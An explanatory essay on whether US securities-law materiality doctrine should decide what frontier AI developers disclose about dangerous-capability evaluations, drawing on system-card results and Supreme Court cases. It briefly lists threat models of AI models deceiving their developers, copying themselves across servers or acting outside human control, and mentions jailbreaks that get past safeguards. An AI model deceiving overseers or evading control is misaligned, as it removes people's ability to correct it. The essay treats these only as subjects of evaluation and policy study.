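# Should the US investor materiality test govern disclosure of dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI?

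## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the US disclosure system

US securities law governs what companies must tell investors, and much of it depends on whether information is "material". A fact is material if a hypothetical "reasonable investor" would probably think it important alongside all the other information available. The Supreme Court set out this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* and *Basic v. Levinson*.

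Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, now evaluate whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks, or itself act outside human control. Nobody had such results in mind when the investor materiality test took shape. Developers publish many of them and keep others to themselves. Whether the investor test should decide which ones they have to disclose depends a good deal on what such a result is and who is supposed to receive it.

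### What an evaluation tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. The developer starts from a threat model, a plausible route from the AI system to a catastrophe, and turns steps along that route into tasks. It then has the model attempt the tasks, or has people attempt them with the model's help, and compares the results with a threshold.

The threshold comes from the developer's own safety framework, a document that describes the capabilities the company would treat as dangerous and the protections it would then add. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. The practice began in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to adopt it. The threats that frameworks most often cover are biological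 weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Some also cover models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers.

Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model is "High" risk in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enabling them to create known threats. Google DeepMind's equivalent refers to extra expected harm "at severe scale". Nobody can directly measure whether a model meets such a threshold, at least not ethically, so developers run a collection of proxy tests and then someone judges whether the model has reached it.

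### What a result looks like

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, shows how complicated these evaluations can get. The company's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

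For CB-1, two long virology tasks tested whether the model could plan every step of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Another test required the model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. The model met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten, well below the lower of two levels of concern. Anthropic doubts that this test tracks real-world success and intends to drop it.

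The human experts also disagreed. Biologists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which roughly means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

Anthropic concluded from this evidence that the model "may cross" CB-1, and applied safeguards as though it had. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas and mistakes that take expertise to catch. In another test, of automated influence campaigns, the model scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed that result as inconclusive because the test no longer seemed to distinguish strong models from one another, and the people being manipulated were simulated.

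A "finding" could therefore mean a raw score, a comparison with a benchmark, or the overall judgment about a threshold, and these can support different conclusions. Someone who saw only the virology scores would think the model had met the threshold, although the overall judgment was qualified with "may".

Outsiders have criticized the judgment step in particular. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's next system card, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) called marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thought most of these assessments turn out fine and agreed that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

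Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree outright about the automation of AI research. In its September card, Anthropic judged that this threshold had not been crossed, partly because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. In November Mowshowitz objected to the same judgment about Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by up to 3, a range that falls on both sides of a doubling.

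Anthropic is not unusually vague for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many of the thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The scores cover written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse. Part of the trouble is that the science is young. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing these risks.

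Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. Developers may have good reasons for such changes, but a rule that required disclosure whenever a model crossed a threshold would let the company decide what triggers disclosure.

### Before and after safeguards

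Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop people misusing a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, running classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, or limiting who gets access. Evaluations run before safeguards are added measure what the model can do, while those run afterwards measure how much of that capability a user can still get out of it.

Anthropic's paired releases illustrate the difference. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when the earlier Fable 5 launched in June, stated that without safeguards the model's cybersecurity abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". The safeguards send questions about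 some topics to a weaker model.

Even measuring a model's capabilities before safeguards takes some work, because a model that refuses a test question looks less capable than it is. For several of its biology tests, Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1. This version had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, but it still occasionally refused.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report evaluation results both with and without safeguards. If a company reports only that its model, as sold, gives no dangerous help, readers can't tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or its safeguards are blocking it. This difference matters if someone finds a jailbreak (a way of talking the model past its safeguards) or steals the weights. If a company reports only raw capability, nobody can tell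 whether the safeguards work.

Their demonstration used models that are now long out of date, but the reasoning still applies. They first tested chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, as a substitute for testing versions without safeguards, which they could not access. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75%. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%, a difference the first test did not show. The researchers offered the exercise as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

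### Who sees the results today

Developers run most dangerous-capability evaluations themselves, so their staff see the results first, followed by some outside evaluators. For Mythos 5.1, METR tested whether the model could speed up AI research, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics helped run an RNA-design challenge that compared the model with 57 human participants. Anthropic says that input from external evaluators contributes to its decisions about model launches.

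A few governments see some evaluation results. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz discusses its work as part of the system card. Anthropic first deployed Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers "in collaboration with the US government". US officials presumably learned a fair amount about the model through this collaboration, but the announcement does not specify which test results they received.

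The public mostly relies on system cards and risk reports. A system card comes out with a new model and describes the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to release it. A risk report appears on its own schedule and covers all of the company's models. Anthropic's August risk report has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, and the public version contains redactions.

This leaves a gap between reports for models that have not been released. The August report describes the company's models as of July 15, 2026. Suppose a developer on that schedule had found in late July that a model still in training had a dangerous capability, and had decided not to release it. Without a release there would be no system card, and the finding would fall after the report's cut-off. Unless a law required disclosure, the public might hear nothing until the next report. Other companies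 have published much less. In July 2025 Bowen and colleagues found no reported safety evaluation for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

### What companies file with the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that oversees US securities markets. A company registers a sale of shares with the SEC before offering them to the general public. The main document in the registration is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and how it plans to use the money raised. A section headed "risk factors" lists what makes the shares risky to buy.

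After that, the company must file an annual report on Form 10-K, with audited accounts, and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. The SEC has proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. That was still a proposal in late November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticized it for overstating the benefits and understating the harms.

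Companies must report certain events on Form 8-K, generally within four business days, instead of waiting for the next periodic report. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*, a guide for ordinary investors, describes the main triggers, including a major contract outside ordinary business, a bankruptcy, a large write-down, a change of auditor, and the departure of a chief executive. The guide's list is not complete, but no item on it concerns a safety finding about a product. A company may choose to report anything else it considers important under an item for "other events".

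An evaluation result could still reach investors through one of the listed events. If a director resigned because of a disagreement over how the company had handled an alarming result, the company would have to briefly describe the disagreement and file any letter the director supplied about it.

Private companies file none of these periodic reports, though the rules against securities fraud still apply to them. They raise money under exemptions from registration from limited groups of investors, such as venture funds and large corporations, who get whatever information they can negotiate. A developer's reporting duties to investors therefore depend on how it raises money, not on how dangerous its models are. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has filed reports for years. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 before it filed publicly for a stock market listing in October 2026.

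### Investors, regulators and the public

Whether developers should disclose dangerous capabilities could easily depend on who receives the information. Stelling and colleagues separate the readers of safety frameworks in a similar way: regulators check legal compliance and look for gaps in the rules, investors assess their exposure, and civil society groups campaign. If Anthropic had not published the two virology scores of 0.81 and 0.87, for example, the case for disclosing them could differ for each of these groups.

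An investor would want to know whether the scores could lead to a delayed launch, expensive safeguards, lawsuits or lost customers. The results after safeguards would probably matter most, since customers pay for the product with safeguards in place, although a theft of the weights would hurt shareholders too. Lawmakers designed the disclosure system for investors, so whether materiality should govern here depends on whether the test still identifies what matters to them when the facts are unfamiliar. Anyone who wants a different test for investors needs to explain why.

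A regulator responsible for public safety could use the same scores to demand more testing, restrict access to the model, or help hospitals and laboratories prepare. For those purposes it would want results from before safeguards were added, and it would want them early, including ambiguous results about models that may never go on sale. The company's share price has no obvious bearing on any of this. The materiality test was not designed to govern reports to a safety regulator, so anyone proposing that use would have to show that the facts important to investors overlap well enough with the facts important to public safety.

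Publication differs from more limited disclosure because it reaches everyone. Independent researchers could check the company's reasoning, and people who might be harmed could press for protection, but someone hoping to make a weapon could also learn which model is worth trying to jailbreak. Deciding what to publish means weighing the benefits of scrutiny against the danger of revealing the details. The investor materiality test measures only a fact's importance to investors, so it doesn't account for that danger.

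The answers do constrain each other, though. Anyone can read an 8-K on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, and Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") generally stops companies with registered shares from giving material news to favored investors or market professionals before everyone else. In practice, a listed developer that must tell its investors about a finding must therefore tell the public. A report to a regulator can stay confidential. A private developer can also brief its few backers in confidence, but it mostly loses that option once thousands of people hold its shares.

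## What makes a fact material to investors

### TSC v. Northway

The modern test came out of a dispute over a takeover. In February 1969 National Industries bought 34% of the voting shares of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family, and put five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. That October the board agreed to liquidate TSC and sell its assets to National. TSC's shareholders would receive National preferred stock and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The two companies sent shareholders a joint proxy statement, the document that asks for their votes, and the shareholders approved the deal. One shareholder, Northway, sued, arguing that the statement had left out important facts about how far National controlled TSC and how good the price was.

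The complaint about the price concerned how the premium was calculated. The proxy statement reported that an investment bank considered the terms fair, partly because shareholders would get a "substantial premium" over the market price. At the market prices printed in the document, the premium was 27% for TSC's preferred shares and 22% for its common shares. But the bank had valued National's warrants at about $3.50 each, while they were trading at $5.25. At the bank's valuation, the premiums fell to 12% and 2%, which the proxy statement did not mention.

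In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's definition of material facts as all those a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The appeals court had used that definition to rule for Northway on these omissions without a trial. The Supreme Court found the threshold too low, because almost anything might matter to someone and companies can owe a lot of money for an omission. Managers who feared being sued could bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information", which would leave them worse informed.

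The Court instead asked whether reasonable shareholders would have thought the missing fact important when they voted, and it required a "substantial likelihood" that they would. Northway did not have to show that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. The Court also said, in words that later cases quote more often, that the omitted fact must be one that would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available".

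The Supreme Court then overturned Northway's early victory. The proxy statement had already disclosed National's 34% stake and its five directors, so the Court was not prepared to say that shareholders obviously needed to know that National's president also chaired TSC's board. Leaving out the stake and the five directors would have been indisputably material. The advertised premiums were 27% and 22%, but measured from early October, with the warrants at $3.50, they were 19% and 14%. TSC's share price had risen after the two companies set the terms, perhaps because of the deal itself. Whether the gap between the two sets of premiums was material was a question for a trial.

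### Basic v. Levinson and uncertain events

*TSC* was about shareholder voting. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the test to fraud in buying and selling shares. The Court also addressed how the test applies to events that may never happen, which it had not done in *TSC*.

Basic Incorporated made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. From September 1976, its officers and directors talked to Combustion Engineering about a merger. Basic issued three public denials during 1977 and 1978, first saying that no negotiations were under way and later that it knew of nothing that would explain the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978, its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, claiming that the false statements had kept the price down.

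The investors sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, which forbids misleading statements about material facts in connection with trading securities. All six justices who took part agreed that *TSC*'s definition of materiality applied. They disagreed only about whether investors had to prove that they relied on the statements.

Basic argued that merger talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. Supporters of that rule said that early talks often collapse, so news of them could mislead investors, that companies need secrecy to negotiate, and that managers should have a clear rule to follow. The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Quoting a lower court, it said the first "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot understand that a deal might fall through. It said the need for secrecy might affect when a company has to disclose talks,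 but not whether investors would consider them important. It also said that making the rule easier for managers to follow did not justify excluding information that investors would want.

The Supreme Court also rejected the appeals court's view that once a company denies merger talks, the talks become material because the denial is false. The Court held that a false statement about something insignificant does not violate the rule. A developer that wrongly described a trivial test result would therefore not commit securities fraud by that error alone.

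For uncertain events, the Court borrowed a test from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, a 1968 decision by the federal appeals court in New York. A mining company had drilled an exploratory hole in Ontario and found a core rich in copper and zinc. One hole could not establish the size of the deposit, but insiders who knew the result bought shares before the public heard about it. The appeals court held that the result was material. Under its test, which lawyers call the probability-magnitude test, materiality depends on how probable the event is and how large it would be "in light of the totality of the company activity".

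The Supreme Court explained that evidence of a merger's probability could include board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations. Its magnitude depends on things like the size of the companies and the premium on offer. The Court agreed with an earlier opinion by the appeals judge Henry Friendly, who had called being bought out "the most important event that can occur in a small corporation's life". Because so much is at stake, merger talks can become material while they are still likely to fail.

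Suppose a company's shares trade at $40, and it is secretly discussing a sale at $60 a share. If the talks fail, the shares stay at $40. With a 10% chance of success, the talks are worth an expected $2 a share, or 5% of the price. At 25%, they are worth $5, or 12.5%. Suppose the company is also 90% likely to sell a warehouse at a gain of 20 cents a share. The expected gain is 18 cents, less than half a percent of the price. A reasonable investor would probably care much more about the talks than about the warehouse sale, even though the warehouse sale is far more likely.

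Whether a fact is material also depends on which company's investors are considering it. If the buyer in this example is worth $400 billion, the $600 million purchase is 0.15% of its value, so the talks could easily be material to the target's shareholders but not to the buyer's. Likewise, a safety finding could be material at a small AI developer but immaterial at a conglomerate. Magnitude here means the size of the effect on the company, so harm to the public counts only to the extent that it affects the company.

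The multiplication is only an aid to thinking. The Court never said how large an expected change would be enough, and it quoted with approval an SEC advisory committee's view that materiality can't be reduced to a numerical formula. It limited its discussion to mergers and expressly left open how to treat other uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts, but lower courts have since applied the test much more widely.

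### The parts of the test

Each phrase in the standard asks for something different:

| Phrase | What it demands |
| --- | --- |
| Substantial likelihood | More than a possibility that the fact would matter, but no proof that it would have changed a decision |
| Reasonable investor | An objective judgment about a hypothetical person, whatever the actual plaintiff thought |
| Significantly altered | A real difference to the investor's picture of the company |
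| Total mix | A comparison with everything else investors could already find out |

The test requires a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would care about a fact, but the event itself, whose probability *Basic* considers, can be unlikely. In the merger example, the deal might have only a 10% chance of closing, but a reasonable investor would very likely care about that chance. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a finding as immaterial just because the catastrophe it points to is improbable.

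It is not obvious how much the hypothetical reasonable investor knows about virology tests. After *Basic*, a company cannot argue that investors are too simple to handle a qualified result, such as Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. When the Supreme Court discussed how information reaches share prices, it relied on the belief that market professionals consider most of the important announcements companies make. So a technical result could presumably matter to a reasonable investor if analysts would interpret it, even if most shareholders could not.

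The facts of *TSC* show how the last two phrases work together. The document already disclosed a 34% stake and five directors, so mentioning the chairman's other job would have added little. Similarly, one more raw score might add little if a developer had already published a long system card reaching the same conclusion, but it could add a great deal if the company had told investors that its models had no dangerous abilities. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a score of 0.87 on a virology task is material without considering what investors already know.

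Materiality is hard to predict. The Supreme Court said in *TSC* that it requires "delicate assessments" that belong mostly to the jury or judge who hears the evidence at trial. A company has to decide whether a fact is material before any trial, and may learn years later that it was wrong.

### Matrixx v. Siracusano

The closest precedent for an inconclusive safety test is a case about a cold remedy. Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a zinc gel and spray that people applied inside the nose. Between 1999 and 2003, the company sold millions of Zicam products and received between 12 and 23 reports of users losing their sense of smell (anosmia), according to *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, an article on the case (Brecher, 2012).

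Two of the reports came from smell specialists, who each told Matrixx about a patient and pointed it to older research linking zinc in the nose to loss of smell. A third researcher presented ten cases to a medical society, and Matrixx refused permission to name Zicam in the presentation. In October 2003 users filed the first of four lawsuits. Matrixx said in its next quarterly report that product liability suits could be costly, but it did not disclose that one had already been filed.

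Meanwhile Matrixx told investors that revenue would grow by 50%, and later by 80%. When news reports raised the link to anosmia in early 2004, the company called it "completely unfounded and misleading". Less than three weeks after the first report, it announced that an expert panel had found too little evidence to say whether zinc gluconate, Zicam's active ingredient, affected the sense of smell.

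When investors sued, Matrixx argued that a handful of reports could not be material unless they were statistically significant. A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than one time in 20. Three federal appeals courts had accepted this argument in earlier drug cases, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in March 2011.

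According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011), the Court reasoned that statistically significant data are not always available, especially when a side effect is rare or subtle. Doctors infer causes from other kinds of evidence, and the Food and Drug Administration sometimes acts on evidence that suggests a drug causes harm without proving it. If doctors and regulators act on such evidence, the Court concluded, "in certain cases reasonable investors would as well".

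The Court did not require drug companies to disclose every report. Investors must show something more than the "mere existence" of reports. That can come from the reports' source, content and context. In this case, Gibson Dunn lists information from three medical experts about more than ten patients, a company official's statement that there had been further reports, four lawsuits by nine people, and the conference presentation. All of it concerned the company's most important product.

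The decision has two limits. First, the Court ruled before any trial. It assumed that the investors' allegations were true and decided only that they were enough for the lawsuit to continue. Second, the lawsuit concerned what Matrixx had said about Zicam's prospects and safety, and a company has no duty to disclose information just because it is material.

The ruling also left open whether Zicam caused anosmia. Bexis pointed out soon afterwards on a drug and medical device law blog that showing materiality does not amount to medical proof that would stand up in court. According to Midpage's summary of a later injury suit, *Michael Nelson v. Matrixx Initiatives* (2015), a user lost because the trial court excluded both experts who blamed Zicam. They had not reliably ruled out age or a recent cold as the cause. The same suspected side effect could therefore matter to investors even though it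 failed as the basis of an injury claim.

Critics thought the Court had left too much unclear. Brecher argued that "something more" gives companies little idea of when they must disclose, and could lead them to disclose the flood of unimportant information that *TSC* warned about. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* faulted the justices for never explaining how anyone could test a series of case reports for statistical significance, and for blurring the difference between significance and causation.

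### How far Matrixx applies to AI evaluations

Under *Matrixx*, a developer could not safely treat a worrying result as immaterial merely because it came from ten test cases or three chemists. The Court's emphasis on source, content and context also applies fairly naturally to capability evaluations. A warning from an independent biosecurity laboratory about the company's main model would weigh more than an odd score from an experimental test that the company's own staff distrust.

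The argument that experts act on imperfect evidence may apply best to AI evaluations. A developer that adds safeguards because of an ambiguous finding, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1, would struggle to argue that no reasonable investor could take the finding seriously.

Statistical significance concerns whether chance could explain a result. With AI evaluations, though, the bigger doubt is often whether the test measures anything that matters outside the laboratory. Anthropic's test of automated influence campaigns, for example, used simulated targets, so running it a thousand more times would not show how real people respond. In *Matrixx*, the Supreme Court refused to require statistical significance, and its reasoning suggests that such results should be considered too, but it did not say how much weight they deserve.

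Faegre Drinker's *Matrixx Catches a Cold* (2011) notes that companies send the FDA close to a million adverse event reports a year. Many of the patients would have fallen ill without the drug, so a report alone shows little about whether the drug caused the illness. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a deliberate experiment that the developer can repeat, so a single evaluation might need less supporting evidence than a single patient's complaint.

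The analogy with *Matrixx* is weakest on the connection to money. Zicam's users had already reported injuries and started suing over a product the company depended on. A virology score does not itself injure anyone, and the model may not be on sale. The score could even be good news for shareholders, since a model that knows more virology may be worth more to pharmaceutical customers. Materiality covers good news as well as bad, but a plaintiff who relied on *Matrixx* would still have to use the probability-magnitude test to show how the result could affect the company's finances.

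### The 5% rule of thumb

Accountants regularly find errors in company accounts and have to decide which ones matter. Many companies and auditors came to assume that an error of less than 5% of a figure such as net income was immaterial.

In 1999, the SEC's staff issued Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, which accepted a 5% threshold as a first step in assessing materiality but said that neither accounting standards nor the law allowed companies to rely on it alone. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million when the true figure is $98 million, and analysts had expected $99 million. The error is only about 2%, but it hides the company's failure to meet expectations. Other warning signs the staff listed include errors that turn a loss into a profit, affect compliance with regulations or loan terms, raise managers' pay, or conceal an unlawful transaction. An error also deserves more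 attention if it concerns a part of the business that the company has described as important to its future. Brecher notes that an intentional misstatement may be unlawful in some circumstances even if it is immaterial.

The bulletin is staff guidance about financial statements, so it does not bind courts, although some have found it persuasive. It is also hard to apply to evaluation findings, because a finding is not an item in the accounts and gives no amount from which to calculate 5%. Even if a company estimated that extra safeguards would cost only 1% of revenue, under the staff's approach it would still have to ask whether the finding threatened its compliance with a safety law or undermined what it had told investors about its most important model.

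### Share prices as evidence

Economists can also test whether investors care about a fact by comparing the company's share price before and after the news, then subtracting the change they would have expected given how the wider market moved. A large remaining change suggests that the fact was material.

Matrixx's shares fell about 12% on January 30, 2004, from $13.55 to $11.97, after the first news report about Zicam. The company issued its denial, and by February 3 the price had recovered to $13.40. On February 6, after the television program *Good Morning America* covered the story, the shares fell 23.8%, from $13.05 to $9.94. Investors very likely cared whether Zicam was safe. It is harder to say how much they cared about the dozen or so early reports, because the news also revealed lawsuits and FDA scrutiny, and bad publicity on national television could hurt sales whatever the science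 showed.

An unchanged share price is even more ambiguous. Investors may not care about the information, they may have known it already, or other news that day may have offset its effect. In *Basic*, the shares kept reaching new highs during 14 months of denials. Justice White, who dissented from the part of the Supreme Court's decision about market prices, suspected that many traders had not believed the company. Appeals courts have disagreed about how much to rely on price reactions. In *Oran v. Stafford* (2000), the Third Circuit treated information as immaterial because its release had not lowered the share price. The Ninth Circuit later declined to adopt such a strict rule. In their 1999 bulletin, the SEC staff advised companies to consider a market reaction that they expect, but called the reaction too crude a measure to settle the question alone.

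Insiders' trades can help show whether a fact is material when the market price does not. The Supreme Court accepted in *Basic* that such trades can indicate materiality, as they did in *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, though they do not change the standard. Executives who sold shares after seeing an alarming evaluation would find it difficult to argue later that the result was unimportant.

For AI developers, price evidence will often be missing or hard to interpret. A private company has no daily market price. When a listed company publishes a system card on the day it launches a model, investors learn about the dangerous capabilities and the new product at the same time, so a rise in the share price could easily hide investors' concern about safety.

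## When a company must speak, and when it may stay silent

A company may lawfully withhold material information unless it has a separate legal duty to disclose it. In *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, the appeals court accepted that the mining company had a good reason to keep its drilling results secret for a while, because it was still buying the surrounding land. The insiders who bought shares in the meantime broke the law. Similarly, a developer that finds its model could help someone make a biological weapon does not have to tell investors just because they would want to know.

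### Where a duty comes from

The most obvious source of a duty to disclose is the SEC's forms. Regulation S-K lists what companies must put in prospectuses and periodic reports, and three of its items could cover a dangerous-capability finding.

Item 101 requires a company to describe its business, including its main products and the regulations that affect it. A company could usually do this without mentioning a test result.

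Item 105, which covers risk factors, requires companies to disclose their material risks, including those from AI systems they provide or deploy (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). It does not require evidence of those risks, so a developer could probably comply by stating that its model has dangerous capabilities and explaining what a serious misuse could cost the company, without publishing any evaluation scores.

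Item 303 requires management to discuss known trends or uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on revenue or income. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in a fifth of next year's revenue, and an alarming evaluation is likely to delay its launch by six months. Item 303 would probably require the company to discuss the delay. If the company can add safeguards cheaply and launch on time, Item 303 probably doesn't apply, however dangerous the capability is.

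Trading creates a different duty. Insiders who know a material secret must disclose it or refrain from trading, and so must a company that buys or sells its own shares. This rule never forces a company to publish anything, because the company and its insiders can choose not to trade. It could still put some pressure to disclose on a developer whose executives hold most of their wealth in its shares, since those executives could not lawfully sell while a material finding stayed secret.

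The remaining duty applies once a company chooses to speak. Rule 10b-5 forbids half-truths, which are accurate statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Most disputes about AI safety statements would probably depend on this rule, because developers say a great deal about safety.

### Macquarie and pure omissions

Until 2024, appeals courts disagreed about whether investors could sue for fraud solely because a company left out something an SEC form required. According to *Supreme Court Rejects Pure Omissions Liability Under Rule 10b-5*, a note by the law firm Katten, most did not allow such suits, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, did.

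A case about fuel oil settled the question. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored bulk liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%. Moab Partners, an investment fund, sued, arguing that Item 303 had required Macquarie to warn investors about the rule.

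In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that private investors cannot sue under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 for a "pure omission". The rule forbids leaving out facts needed to make "the statements made" not misleading, so an investor has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

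Moab objected that companies could now hide required information without consequences. The Court answered that investors can still sue when a missing Item 303 disclosure turns another of the company's statements into a half-truth, and that the SEC can still enforce its own rules. It did not decide whether silence could be part of a wider fraudulent scheme under other parts of Rule 10b-5. The Court set aside the Second Circuit's ruling in Moab's favor and sent the case back.

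This makes silence safer for a developer than a partial account, at least against investors' fraud suits. Publishing a detailed system card gives plaintiffs hundreds more sentences to examine than publishing nothing. That is an awkward incentive if the aim is to get developers to reveal more.

### Omnicare and opinions

Many of a developer's most important safety statements are opinions. For example, Anthropic concluded from mixed evidence that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" one threshold and falls short of another, and no single fact can prove that judgment right or wrong.

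The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes. When it sold shares to the public, it said in its registration statement (the filing that contains the prospectus) that it believed its contracts complied with the law. CaseBriefsCo's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, a summary for law students, notes that Omnicare disclosed, among other caveats, that states had taken action against drug manufacturers for offering payments to pharmacies. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued.

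The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable for an opinion it does not believe. It can also be liable if the opinion contains a false statement of fact, as in "we believe our model is safe because it failed every virology test" when the model had passed some, or if the opinion leaves out facts about how the company reached its view and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take the opinion to mean.

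In the Court's example of the last of these, a company says it believes its conduct is lawful. Investors will assume that it has asked a lawyer, and if it hasn't, the statement may mislead them. But the Court also said that an opinion is not misleading simply because the company knows "some fact cutting the other way". A company whose six senior lawyers approve of a practice need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts.

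Under the ruling, if six biologists on a panel thought a model gave little help and one disagreed, the developer could probably say it believed the risk was low without mentioning the dissent. The same statement could mislead if the developer had never run the relevant tests, or if most of the panel had been alarmed. But an investor could not just allege that the developer's judgment was poor. According to *Securities Act of 1933*, a summary of the ruling, the investor has to identify particular material facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge.

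The Court sent the case back because the appeals court had used the wrong standard. *Omnicare* was about registration statements, but several appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to fraud claims under Rule 10b-5.

### Alphabet, Facebook and risks that have already happened

Risk factors usually describe what "could" or "may" happen, which can mislead investors if the company knows that it already has.

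The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, took this view in *In re Alphabet* (2021). Investors alleged that Google had discovered in early 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors, which warned that privacy failures could harm the business, had not materially changed. Alphabet's shares fell after *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the problem that October.

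The court allowed much of the case to continue. Google had already fixed the flaw, but this did not persuade the court, because Google's business depends on users' trust and a repair could not undo three years of exposure. This reasoning is relevant to any developer that says it need not mention a dangerous capability because it has since added safeguards. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alphabet's appeal in 2022, and the company agreed in 2024 to settle for $350 million.

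The Facebook case began with a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people installed in 2014, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which summarizes the allegations. The app collected data about them and their friends. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica bought some of the data and used information about tens of millions of people to profile American voters. Facebook asked the firm to delete the data, and the firm said it had. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook nevertheless described misuse of data by outsiders as something that could happen. When newspapers reported in March 2018 that the data still existed, Facebook's shares fell nearly 7% on the next trading day and another 2.5% the day after.

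The district judge dismissed the investors' case three times. The Ninth Circuit revived part of it in *In re Facebook* (2023), holding that the investors had adequately alleged that some risk statements were false or misleading, even without alleging that Facebook knew how much the misuse would harm its business. Facebook's general warning that it could not guarantee security did not protect it. But the court rejected claims about risk statements that did not concern the kind of misuse Cambridge Analytica committed, so liability depends partly on whether the warning concerns the kind of event that occurred.

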